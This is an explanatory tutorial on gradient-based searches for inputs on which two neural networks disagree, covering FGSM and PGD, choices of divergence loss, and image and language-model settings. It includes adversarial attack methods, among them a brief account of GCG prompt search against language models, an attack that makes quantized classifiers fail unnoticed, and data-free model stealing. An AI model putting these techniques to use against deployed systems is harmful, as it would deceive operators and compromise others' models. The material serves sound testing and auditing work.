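# Gradient-based search for inputs on which two neural networks disagree

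## What the search looks for and what it needs

A divergence search compares two neural networks that do the same job. It starts from an input, such as a photograph, and changes it in small steps to move the two networks' outputs apart, while the networks themselves stay fixed. Each step follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input separates the outputs fastest.

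The usual way to compare two networks is to run both on a test set and count correct answers. This works badly for finding differences. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) points out that two accurate networks will mostly agree on test images of the kind they trained on. Inputs on which they disagree may still exist outside the test set, and a search can look for them directly.

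### The problem as a formula

$$\max_{x \in S} \; D\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. The two networks, $f$ and $g$, are functions that each turn the list into an output. The divergence $D$ takes the two outputs and returns a single number, which is zero when they are equal and larger the further apart they are. The permitted set $S$ contains all the inputs that the search may consider, and the whole expression is the largest divergence that any input in $S$ produces.

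What the search can find depends heavily on $S$. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, allow any input whose values fall between set lower and upper limits, because they want to know whether two networks agree across a whole domain. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, keep the search close to one real example, the seed input $x_0$, by requiring $\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$. The left side is the distance from the seed, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound, the largest change that the search may make. A small $\epsilon$ keeps a photograph of a car looking like that car. Without such a bound, the search may end in visual noise that the two networks classify differently but people cannot interpret, as Golan and colleagues found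 with many of their pairs.

The outputs need a word too. A classifier first computes one score per class, its logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and then turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model makes this conversion at every position in a text, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. $D$ can compare logits or probabilities. Comparing only the winning labels would not help a gradient-based search, because a label stays constant as the input changes and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

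### Following the gradient

The input gradient, written $\nabla_x$, has one entry for each number in the input, giving the rate at which a chosen output or loss changes as that number changes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which brought this kind of search to neural networks, explains that the search varies the input and holds the weights constant, while training does the reverse. Both compute their gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back toward the input.

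For a pair of networks the gradient has a neat form. Suppose each network outputs a single number, the divergence is $|f(x) - g(x)|$, and $f$ is currently the larger. Then

$$\nabla_x |f(x) - g(x)| = \nabla_x f(x) - \nabla_x g(x)$$

Whatever the two networks have in common cancels, and what remains is the direction that raises $f$ relative to $g$.

Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights of both models. Search is still possible with black-box access, where one can only submit inputs and read outputs, but it is slower in principle. Matos Júnior and colleagues' tool, for example, changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if the result improves.

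The techniques come from work on single models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The changes have to be tailored. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas tailored changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread left none.

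Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The weights are $\theta$ and the correct label is $y$. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to $+1$ or $-1$, so every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss.

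According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such tiny changes matter because they add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$, the step moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and weights averaging 0.01 (figures chosen for illustration), the sum moves by about 10, and a logit that rises by 10 multiplies the odds of its class by about 22,000. Real networks are not linear, but in 2014 they were close enough to linear for the step to work. With a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the single step gave one digit classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

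Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and the projection $\Pi_S$ returns the result to the nearest point of the permitted set. With a bound of 8/255 per pixel, a step that carries a pixel 9/255 away from the seed gets cut back to 8/255. (The name says descent although the attack climbs. Descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

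To search a pair, Amir and colleagues keep this loop and replace the loss with the divergence:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(f(x_t), g(x_t))\big)\Big)$$

The correct label $y$ has dropped out of the formula.

The loop is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers, which suggested to them that other gradient methods would not do much better. This evidence covers only gradient methods applied to single models. For pairs, Amir and colleagues compared gradient attacks with a verification program that brackets the maximum divergence to within a chosen tolerance. On 120 pairs of small networks that control internet traffic, the one-step attack matched the verifier on 70 pairs and PGD matched it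 on 104. PGD's result was too low on the other 16. These networks take only 30 input numbers, so there is little reason to expect PGD to match the maximum more often on large ones. A divergence that a search finds is real, but it is only a lower bound on the maximum, and a search that finds none does not prove that the two models agree.

Networks built since the 2010s still have the weakness that these searches exploit. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report that bounded changes to an image still reduce the performance of standard models that read both images and text to near zero. Text is harder to attack because a token can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can be by 1/255. Searches over text such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore use the gradient only to propose replacement tokens, then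 test them by running the model.

### Three kinds of pair

Two independently trained models are the most loosely related kind of pair. Pei and colleagues compared three well-known image classifiers with different architectures. Amir and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. When such a pair disagrees, anything that went into either model can be the cause.

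A model and its modified copy are a more closely matched pair. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) studied copies that engineers had shrunk to run on phones and cameras, either by quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits) or by pruning (setting unimportant weights to zero). Quantization lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, by only two points, from 72.1% to 70.1%, but the original and the copy disagreed on 8.1% of the test images by the paper's count. Only the original was right on 1,510 images, and only the copy was right on 925. Most of these changes cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the two-point drop reflects only about a quarter of them. In such pairs, the reference model is the one whose behaviour should stay the same, and the target model is the one whose behaviour the search tries to change.

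The most similar pair of networks is one set of weights run at two numerical precisions, so the two differ only in rounding. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as two implementations of the same program.

The more alike two networks are, the fewer possible explanations there are for a disagreement, but the harder it tends to be to find one. When Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with variants of itself, the search took more steps for variants closer to the original.

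### Why no correct label is needed, and what that costs

Software engineers have long tested programs such as C compilers by giving several of them the same input and looking for different results. This practice, called differential testing, doesn't require them to write down the right answer in advance. Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks, where right answers are hard to get. They note that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

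If an input has one correct label and two classifiers give it different labels, at least one classifier is wrong. Golan and colleagues add that this holds however one defines correctness. The search can also make large changes to an image, because a disagreement between the two models counts even if the image now shows something else. An attack on a single model has to assume that the true label survives the change, which is safe only if the change is small.

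A disagreement does not show which model is wrong, and both may be. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this problem first among the drawbacks of differential testing. A disagreement also implies an error only when there is one correct answer. If two language models suggest different names for a cat, the difference is not evidence that either made an error.

The bigger limitation is shared error. Where both networks give the same wrong output, $D$ is zero, so nothing guides the search towards that input. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017 but thought it a minor issue in practice, because people mostly build and train networks independently, so the networks should be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

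For language models this now looks too optimistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

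All of these figures come from ordinary questions, not from inputs that a search had optimized, so they do not measure the share of errors that a divergence search would miss. But they weaken the assumption that separate training makes shared mistakes rare. They also weaken the case for using the networks' majority vote to label each input found, as Pei and colleagues did. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right 98.4% of the time.

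The search misses errors that both networks share. This matters when the goal is to find errors in general, but not when the goal is to learn what quantization did to a model, because quantization did not cause the errors that the copy shares with the original.

### What people use it for

In software-style testing, developers can use the search to find failures to repair or, as in *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), to choose between models whose differences don't appear in their accuracy scores. To compare classifiers with human judgement, Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 images on which digit classifiers disagreed, and measured which classifier best predicted the people's answers. The search can also serve as an attack. Hao and colleagues' method made quantized classifiers fail while the originals stayed right on 92.3 to 97% of images, so an operator who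 checks a suspicious image on the original notices nothing. An input that gets an unusual answer from one model can later help identify that model behind an interface. To audit for unwanted behaviour, Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a twin trained on data in which 30% of the nines were mislabelled as ones, and used the inputs they found to trace 95.6% of the corrupted examples.

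### What a run requires

- The weights of both models, and enough memory to run each one forwards and backwards.
- A common input format. Two image classifiers may expect different sizes or colour scales, and two language models may split the same text into different tokens; the search then needs a conversion that gradients can pass through, or some way around it.
- A loss, which is the divergence or a smooth stand-in for it, sometimes with extra terms such as a penalty for disturbing the reference model.
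- A seed input. Pei and colleagues began with unlabelled test examples that all their networks classified alike, so that any later disagreement was the work of the search. Golan and colleagues began with random noise.
- Limits on the change. These can be a perturbation bound, or a rule about what may happen in the world: in one setting Pei and colleagues let the search only brighten or darken the whole image.
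- A budget, since a search that has found nothing could always go on. Pei and colleagues gave up after 1,000 steps when they compared near-identical networks. Anyone who plans to interpret the result needs to set aside the same budget for a control pair, two models whose only difference is harmless.
- A test for success, separate from the loss, because a loss can rise a long way without any change that matters. For Pei and colleagues it was enough that the predicted classes differed. Golan and colleagues were stricter: each model had to give its own class a probability of at least 0.75 and the other model's class no more than 0.25.

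## Choosing the measure of disagreement

A divergence search follows the gradient of $D$, so the choice of $D$ determines which disagreements it can find. A poor choice can leave the search with almost no gradient to follow, or lead it to inputs where $D$ is large although the two models behave alike.

In the formulas below, model $f$ has logits $u$ and probabilities $p$, and model $g$ has logits $v$ and probabilities $q$. Logarithms are natural.

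### Losses that fix the outcome in advance

The simplest loss compares the probability that each model gives to one class or token $y$:

$$D = p_y - q_y$$

This measure runs from $-1$ to $1$ and reaches $1$ when $f$ gives $y$ probability 1 and $g$ gives it probability 0. Hao and colleagues used it with the correct label as $y$, the original classifier as $f$ and the quantized copy as $g$, and multiplied the second term by a weight $c$ that balances the two models.

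The same loss works on text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, asked language models to pick a letter at random, then searched for a prefix that made one model pick a chosen letter while an unrelated model did not. Subtracting the unrelated model's probability removes easy solutions, such as a prefix that tells the model to output the letter c, because they raise both probabilities and the difference hardly changes.

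Two models can assign very different probabilities and still make the same decision. If $f$ gives $y$ a probability of 0.95 and $g$ gives it 0.55, then $D$ is 0.40 and both models choose $y$. The search also starts slowly when both models are confident, because the slope of $p_y$ with respect to its own logit is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.25 when $p_y$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999.

Golan and colleagues wanted two classifiers to see two different things, so they chose a class $a$ for one and a class $b$ for the other:

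$$D = \min\{p_a,\; q_b\}$$

The score $\min(p_a, q_b)$ ranges from 0 to 1. With softmax probabilities, any value above 0.5 means that $f$ chooses $a$ and $g$ chooses $b$. Taking the minimum prevents a high probability from one model from offsetting a low one from the other. For example, 0.99 and 0.01 average to 0.5, but their minimum is 0.01. Golan and colleagues used classifiers that scored every digit separately, so one classifier could give high probabilities to both 3 and 7 for the same image. They therefore added two more terms to the minimum, $1-p_b$ and $1-q_a$, which are small when a model also gives a high probability to the other model's class.

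The gradient of a minimum is the gradient of its smallest term alone. If that term is a probability near zero, there is almost nothing to follow. So the search itself ran on a smooth version built from logits:

$$\tilde{D} = -\log \sum_{i} e^{-\alpha l_i}$$

The four values $l_i$ are $u_a$, $-u_b$, $v_b$ and $-v_a$, and $\alpha$ controls the smoothness. Each term's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{-\alpha l_i}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and values of 3, 2, 4 and $-1$, the last term gets 93% of it. The search thus works mostly on the condition furthest from holding, but the other three still have some influence.

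The drawback is that someone has to choose the pair of classes first. Ten digits make 90 ordered pairs, and Golan and colleagues could try all of them for every pair of models. A thousand classes make 999,000 pairs, and for problems of that size they suggest trying only a sample.

Paired targets apply the same idea to language models. The searcher picks a text $a$ for the reference model $f$ and a text $b$ for the target model $g$, and minimizes

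$$-\log q(b \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(a \mid x)$$

For example, the prompt might ask for a season, with "Spring" as the text for the reference model and "Autumn" for the target. Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is zero when the model is certain to produce its text and has no upper limit. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reference model's answer counts, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1.

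If the two models are identical and $\lambda = 1$, the loss cannot fall below $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, because one model cannot give two different answers a total probability above 1. A loss below 1.39 therefore means that the two models' probabilities differ. Identical models reach this minimum when each answer has a probability of one half, so for two nearly identical models the search moves towards inputs on which the two answers are about equally likely. On those inputs, a tiny difference between the models can change which answer is more likely. Wang and colleagues similarly describe their search as moving towards the decision boundary.

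The sum can also fall because one model assigns very high probability to its target text while the other makes no progress. Wang and colleagues guard against this by checking both models' actual answers at every step. Another remedy, suited to quantized models, is a hinge loss, which ignores a term once it passes a set margin. Such remedies don't address the main limitation of paired targets, which is that they find only the disagreement someone thought to specify.

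### Losses over all outputs

Other losses compare the two models on every class or token at once, so nobody has to guess where they differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the most common:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, because the first distribution supplies the weights. If $p$ belongs to the reference model and $q$ to the target, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is large where the target gives very little probability to outputs that the reference still produces, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is large where the target produces outputs that the reference almost never would. The second is therefore the better one to maximize when looking for behavior that fine-tuning has added to a model.

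KL divergence can grow because of outputs that hardly ever occur. Suppose there are two possible outputs, and the reference model $p$ gives one of them a probability of 1%. If the target model $q$ gives that output a probability of one in a million, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.08. If $q$ gives it one in a trillion, the divergence rises to 0.22, although no user would notice the change. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.01 in both cases. A search that maximizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ can therefore keep increasing it by making an improbable output even less probable under $q$.

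The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each model with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence runs from 0 to $\log 2$, about 0.69, and does not depend on the order of the models. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) preferred it to KL in *Sparse but Critical* for these two reasons, and because it stays defined when some tokens have a probability of zero. Such zeros arise because memory limits often force researchers to keep only the most probable tokens, and they may leave KL undefined. Because JS has an upper limit, its gradient fades once the two distributions barely overlap, but by then the search has found a disagreement.

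JS has worked as a search objective on images. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) trained a student network to copy a teacher without real photographs. They made the training images by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels along the gradient. One version added a term that rewarded JS divergence between teacher and student, with gradients running through both networks, as in a divergence search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the extra term raised the student's accuracy for three pairs of networks, from 84.2% to 90.8%, from 83.8% to 90.4% and from 91.4% to 93.3%. However, a student that is still learning differs a lot from its teacher, and the experiment did not compare JS with other divergences.

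The L1 distance skips probabilities and adds up the differences between logits:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |u_i - v_i|$$

The sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' logits is at least zero and has no upper limit. Its weakness is that it counts every output equally, however improbable. If two language models share a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and every logit differs by 0.01, the sum is 1,000, whereas a difference of 5 in the logit of the one token that matters adds only 5.

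### Why KL is weak when models nearly agree

Many of the most interesting pairs of networks, such as a model and its quantized copy, agree on almost all inputs. The KL divergence between their outputs has a small gradient on those inputs, as a short derivation shows.

Write $g$'s logits as $v = u + \delta$, where $\delta$ lists the gap in each logit, and let $A(u) = \log\sum_j e^{u_j}$. Softmax then gives $\log p_i = u_i - A(u)$, and substituting this into the definition of KL leaves

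$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = A(u+\delta) - A(u) - \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i$$

The slope of $A$ in the logit $u_i$ is $p_i$. Its second derivatives form the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, which has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. Expanding $A(u+\delta)$ to second order cancels everything except the squared term:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)\,\delta$$

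KL is about half the variance of the logit gaps, with each output weighted by its probability. Because variance is quadratic in the gaps, the gradient shrinks in proportion to them. The weights shrink the gradient further when the model is confident, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero whenever $p_i$ is close to 0 or 1.

With two classes, only the difference between a model's two logits affects its probabilities. If that difference is 1.0 in $f$ and 1.1 in $g$, $f$ gives the first class a probability of 0.731 and $g$ gives it 0.750. KL is about 0.001, and its slope with respect to $g$'s logit difference is exactly the difference between the two probabilities, 0.019. The L1 distance between the logits, once centred as described below, is 0.1, and its slope is 1. The table adds three cases.

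| Logit difference in $f$ | Logit difference in $g$ | KL | Slope of KL | Slope of L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.000004 | 0.00009 | 1 |

The last row is typical of ordinary test images, on which both models give one class a probability of about 99.9%. The logits differ as much as in the second row, but the slope of KL is about 200 times smaller.

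The same contrast appears in the input gradients. For L1 the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_1 = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(u_i - v_i)\,\big(\nabla_x u_i - \nabla_x v_i\big)$$

When the two networks nearly agree, the gradient of KL sums the same differences, $\nabla_x u_i - \nabla_x v_i$, but weights each by an entry of $\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)(u-v)$ instead of by a sign. The KL weights therefore shrink to zero with $u-v$, while the L1 weights stay at $+1$ or $-1$. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Data-Free Model Extraction* but called it a hypothesis, which they could not prove in general without further assumptions about the data and about how the two models converge.

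JS does not help with this problem. For small gaps it is about a quarter of KL, so its slope for 1.0 and 1.1 is only about 0.005.

How much a small gradient matters depends on the optimizer. The sign step in PGD discards the gradient's size, so shrinking every entry by the same factor doesn't change the step, as long as the entries don't round to zero. The size does matter if the step length depends on it, or if the loss has a second term, such as a penalty for disturbing the reference model, whose gradient can outweigh the first. If the two models agree exactly on the seed input, neither KL nor L1 gives a direction, because KL has zero gradient there and L1 has a kink.

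### Centring the logits

Two models can have different logits but identical probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between a model's logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, but the L1 distance between the two sets is 30. A search on raw logits could therefore increase its loss for a long time by raising all of one model's logits equally, without changing either model's probabilities.

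Subtracting each model's mean logit first fixes this. Both sets above then become 1, 0 and $-1$, and the distance between them is zero. A loss built from the difference between two logits of the same model doesn't need this step, because the constant cancels.

Truong and colleagues needed centring because the model they studied returned only probabilities. The logarithm of a probability equals the logit plus an unknown constant, which varies from image to image. Subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities recovered the logits of three trained classifiers to within about 0.00002, because the true logits already had a mean very close to zero. Without the subtraction, the average error was between 3.9 and 5.

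### What the model extraction experiment found

Truong and colleagues studied how an attacker could steal a classifier by sending it images and reading the probabilities it returns, without access to its weights or training data. The attacker trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a student, which learns to copy the victim's answers. The generator learns to produce images on which the student and the victim disagree, and the student then learns from those images. This repeats the divergence search against an improving student, so the two models agree more and more as training continues.

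The researchers ran the whole procedure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) with three measures of disagreement: L1 on centred logits, KL divergence, and L1 on uncentred log-probabilities.

| Data | Victim's accuracy | Student, L1 with centring | Student, KL | Student, L1 without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| SVHN | 96.2% | 95.2% | 84.7% | 94.4% |

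L1 beat KL by more than 10 points on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the centring hurt even more than switching to KL. Truong and colleagues also measured the input gradients during training. Consistent with the derivation, KL's gradient shrank markedly as the student's accuracy approached the victim's, while L1's shrank more slowly and by less.

This evidence applies only indirectly to a divergence search. The experiment trained a generator that makes many images, whereas a search adjusts one input at a time. The attacker had no white-box access, so it roughly estimated each gradient through the victim from a single random direction. The student and the generator also shared a loss, so some of the gap may come from how well each loss teaches the student. The experiment measured how good the student became, not how large a disagreement each loss could find between two fixed models.

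In a follow-up, *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) trained two students and had the generator maximize the L1 distance between their outputs. This is closer to the white-box case because the attacker owns both students, so the gradients are exact. If the two students disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with the victim. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.5% to 45.3% on CIFAR-100, though part of the gain may come from averaging the two students' answers in the final test. Beetham and colleagues chose L1 because of the earlier result and did not compare it with KL, so their work shows that L1 works well with exact gradients but doesn't test whether it works better than KL.

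### Measuring disagreement between texts

Since a language model gives a separate distribution at every position in its answer, $D$ also needs a rule for which positions to count.

The rule that takes the least compute is to compare only the first token after the prompt. One forward pass through each model gives its exact distribution over that token, and any of the losses above can compare the two distributions. This can mislead, because two models may open with "Sure" and "Certainly" but then write the same answer, or open the same way and disagree three sentences later.

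A broader measure adds up the divergence along a fixed continuation $y$:

$$D_y(x) = \sum_{t} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens of $y$ before position $t$. Both models receive the same text, and the measure compares their next-token predictions at each position. One forward pass through each model still computes the predictions at all positions. One of the two models usually generates the continuation.

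Most of the terms in this sum may be close to zero. The Qwen Pilot Team compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, using the trained versions' own solutions to competition mathematics problems as the continuations. JS was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The few remaining positions still had a large effect. When the original model wrote the solutions but a small fraction of the tokens came from the trained version, it recovered much of the trained version's advantage. An average over all positions would hide such differences, so a sum, or the largest few terms, is a better objective.

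Not every large KL term reflects an important difference between the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested whether the positions with the highest KL reveal how two models' behaviour differs. The study fed both models answers that one model had written to real users' prompts. It divided the KL at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is, so that positions where both were unsure would not score highly just for that reason. The examples it found were mostly about formatting, such as whether a model marks its options with headings or bold text. No search had optimized these prompts, but a search that maximizes this score could also reach a high value through trivial formatting differences.

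As the search changes the prompt, the fixed continuation $y$ may also become an answer that neither model would give. Disagreement about how to continue $y$ is then weak evidence of what users would see.

The most complete measure covers every answer that the models could give:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The sum runs over infinitely many texts, so nobody can compute it exactly for two neural language models. The usual estimate samples some answers from $f$ and averages $\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$ over them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it can be negative although the true value never is. For example, if $f$ gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $g$ gives each 0.5, the true KL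 is 0.02, but the estimate from a single sample is either 0.18 or $-0.22$.

Amini and colleagues' improved estimate also samples answers from $f$, but it computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position and adds up the results. This is the same sum along a continuation as above, but with a fresh continuation each time. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. They tested it by comparing GPT-2, a small language model, with a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Both estimates averaged 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimate and 0.11 for the improved one, so the simple estimate would need about twice as many samples to match it.

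The gradient needs care, because changing the prompt also changes which answers $f$ gives. Differentiating the sum above gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \nabla_x \log q(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}$ is the average over answers sampled from $f$. The first term makes $f$ more likely to give answers that are improbable under $g$, and software that treats the samples as fixed omits it. The second term makes the sampled answers less probable under $g$. Amini and colleagues derive the first term for changes to a model's weights. A divergence search also has the second term because the input affects both models.

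Keeping the sampled answers fixed is simpler. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues did this in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) for a related problem with one model and two prompts. They sampled 100 answers to an original prompt, then searched for a different prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. No extra term was necessary because the sampled answers did not depend on the prompt being searched for. A search on two models can likewise sample answers at the seed prompt and score both models on them, but it should draw new answers as the prompt moves away from the seed.

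Even a perfect estimate of the KL divergence would measure differences in wording, which may have little to do with meaning. Melamed and colleagues compared a request to name two ways to aerate soil with a question about how to aerate the soil in one's garden, and the KL between the answers was 19.4. When they compared the same request with an unreadable string of tokens that their search had found, the KL was only 3.7. A search can also raise the KL just by making the answers longer, because the KL of an answer is a sum of terms that are never negative.

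Some models, such as image generators, do not produce a distribution that is easy to compare. *DriftScope* (2026) instead compares the cross-attention maps inside two versions of an image generator. These maps record how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. The method searches for a prompt that maximizes the L1 difference between the two versions' maps, then ranks the words by how much each contributes to that difference. The two networks must have corresponding internal parts, and a difference between their maps may not be visible in the picture.

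### Which loss suits which purpose

| Purpose | Loss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make a modified classifier miss a known class while the original still recognizes it | Difference in one class's probability | Both models may still choose that class |
| Make two classifiers see two chosen classes | Minimum of two class probabilities, in its smooth form on logits | Someone must choose the pair of classes first |
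| Get a chosen text from each of two language models | Paired targets | Finds only the disagreement specified in advance |
| Find any difference between two models that nearly agree | L1 distance between centred logits | Improbable outputs count as much as probable ones |
| Find something that the target model has started to do | KL with the target model first | Weak gradient near agreement |
| Find something that the target model has stopped doing | KL with the reference model first | Weak gradient near agreement, and growth on outputs that hardly ever occur |
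| Compare many inputs or positions on one scale | JS divergence | Even weaker gradient near agreement |
| Compare complete answers from two language models | KL over sampled answers, with exact terms at each position | Length and wording can raise it without a change in meaning |

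## Changing an image step by step until two models disagree

Once a loss is chosen, a divergence search on images starts from a photograph that both models classify correctly and repeatedly adjusts its pixels until only one model still classifies it correctly.

### The loop

Let $f$ be the reference model and $g$ the target model, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The search should change $g$'s prediction without changing $f$'s.

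1. Choose a seed image $x_0$ that both models classify correctly, and call its class $y$. If nobody has labelled the image, the class on which the two models agree can stand in for $y$.
2. Run the current image through both models and compute the joint loss, for example $p_y - c\,q_y$, where the weight $c$ sets how much $g$ counts.
3. Compute the input gradient, $\nabla_x p_y - c\,\nabla_x q_y$. Each model contributes its own part, so a machine that cannot hold both models at once can process them one after the other and subtract.
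4. Move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
5. Project the result back, so that every pixel is within $\epsilon$ of its value in the seed and within the valid range of brightness.
6. Run both models on the new image. Stop if $f$ still answers $y$ and $g$ does not.
7. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

The test in step 6 adds almost no cost, because the next round needs the same two forward passes anyway.

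Common settings are a bound of 8/255 and a step of 1/255. A pixel then needs eight steps to reach its limit, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign. Steps of 1/255 also keep each pixel at one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary image file can store. Smaller steps produce values that are rounded when the image is saved. This can undo a narrow disagreement, so the final test should use the saved image.

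### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the input has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each model computes one score. A positive score means the correct class:

$$f = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 \qquad\qquad g = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$$

The search starts at $(0.04, 0)$, where both scores are 0.04, and takes one step of size 0.1.

An ordinary attack on $g$ alone is designed to lower $g$. The direction that lowers it fastest is $(-1, 0.5)$, whose signs are $(-1, +1)$, so $x_1$ falls by 0.1 and $x_2$ rises by 0.1. A divergence search raises $f - g$ instead. The $x_1$ terms cancel in $f - g$, leaving $x_2$, so only $x_2$ changes.

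| | Point | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| After lowering $g$ alone | (−0.06, 0.1) | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| After raising $f - g$ | (0.04, 0.1) | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Searching only for a lower $g$ makes both models wrong, because it reduces $x_1$, which lowers $f$ and $g$ equally. Raising $f - g$ instead leaves $x_1$ unchanged and makes only $g$ wrong.

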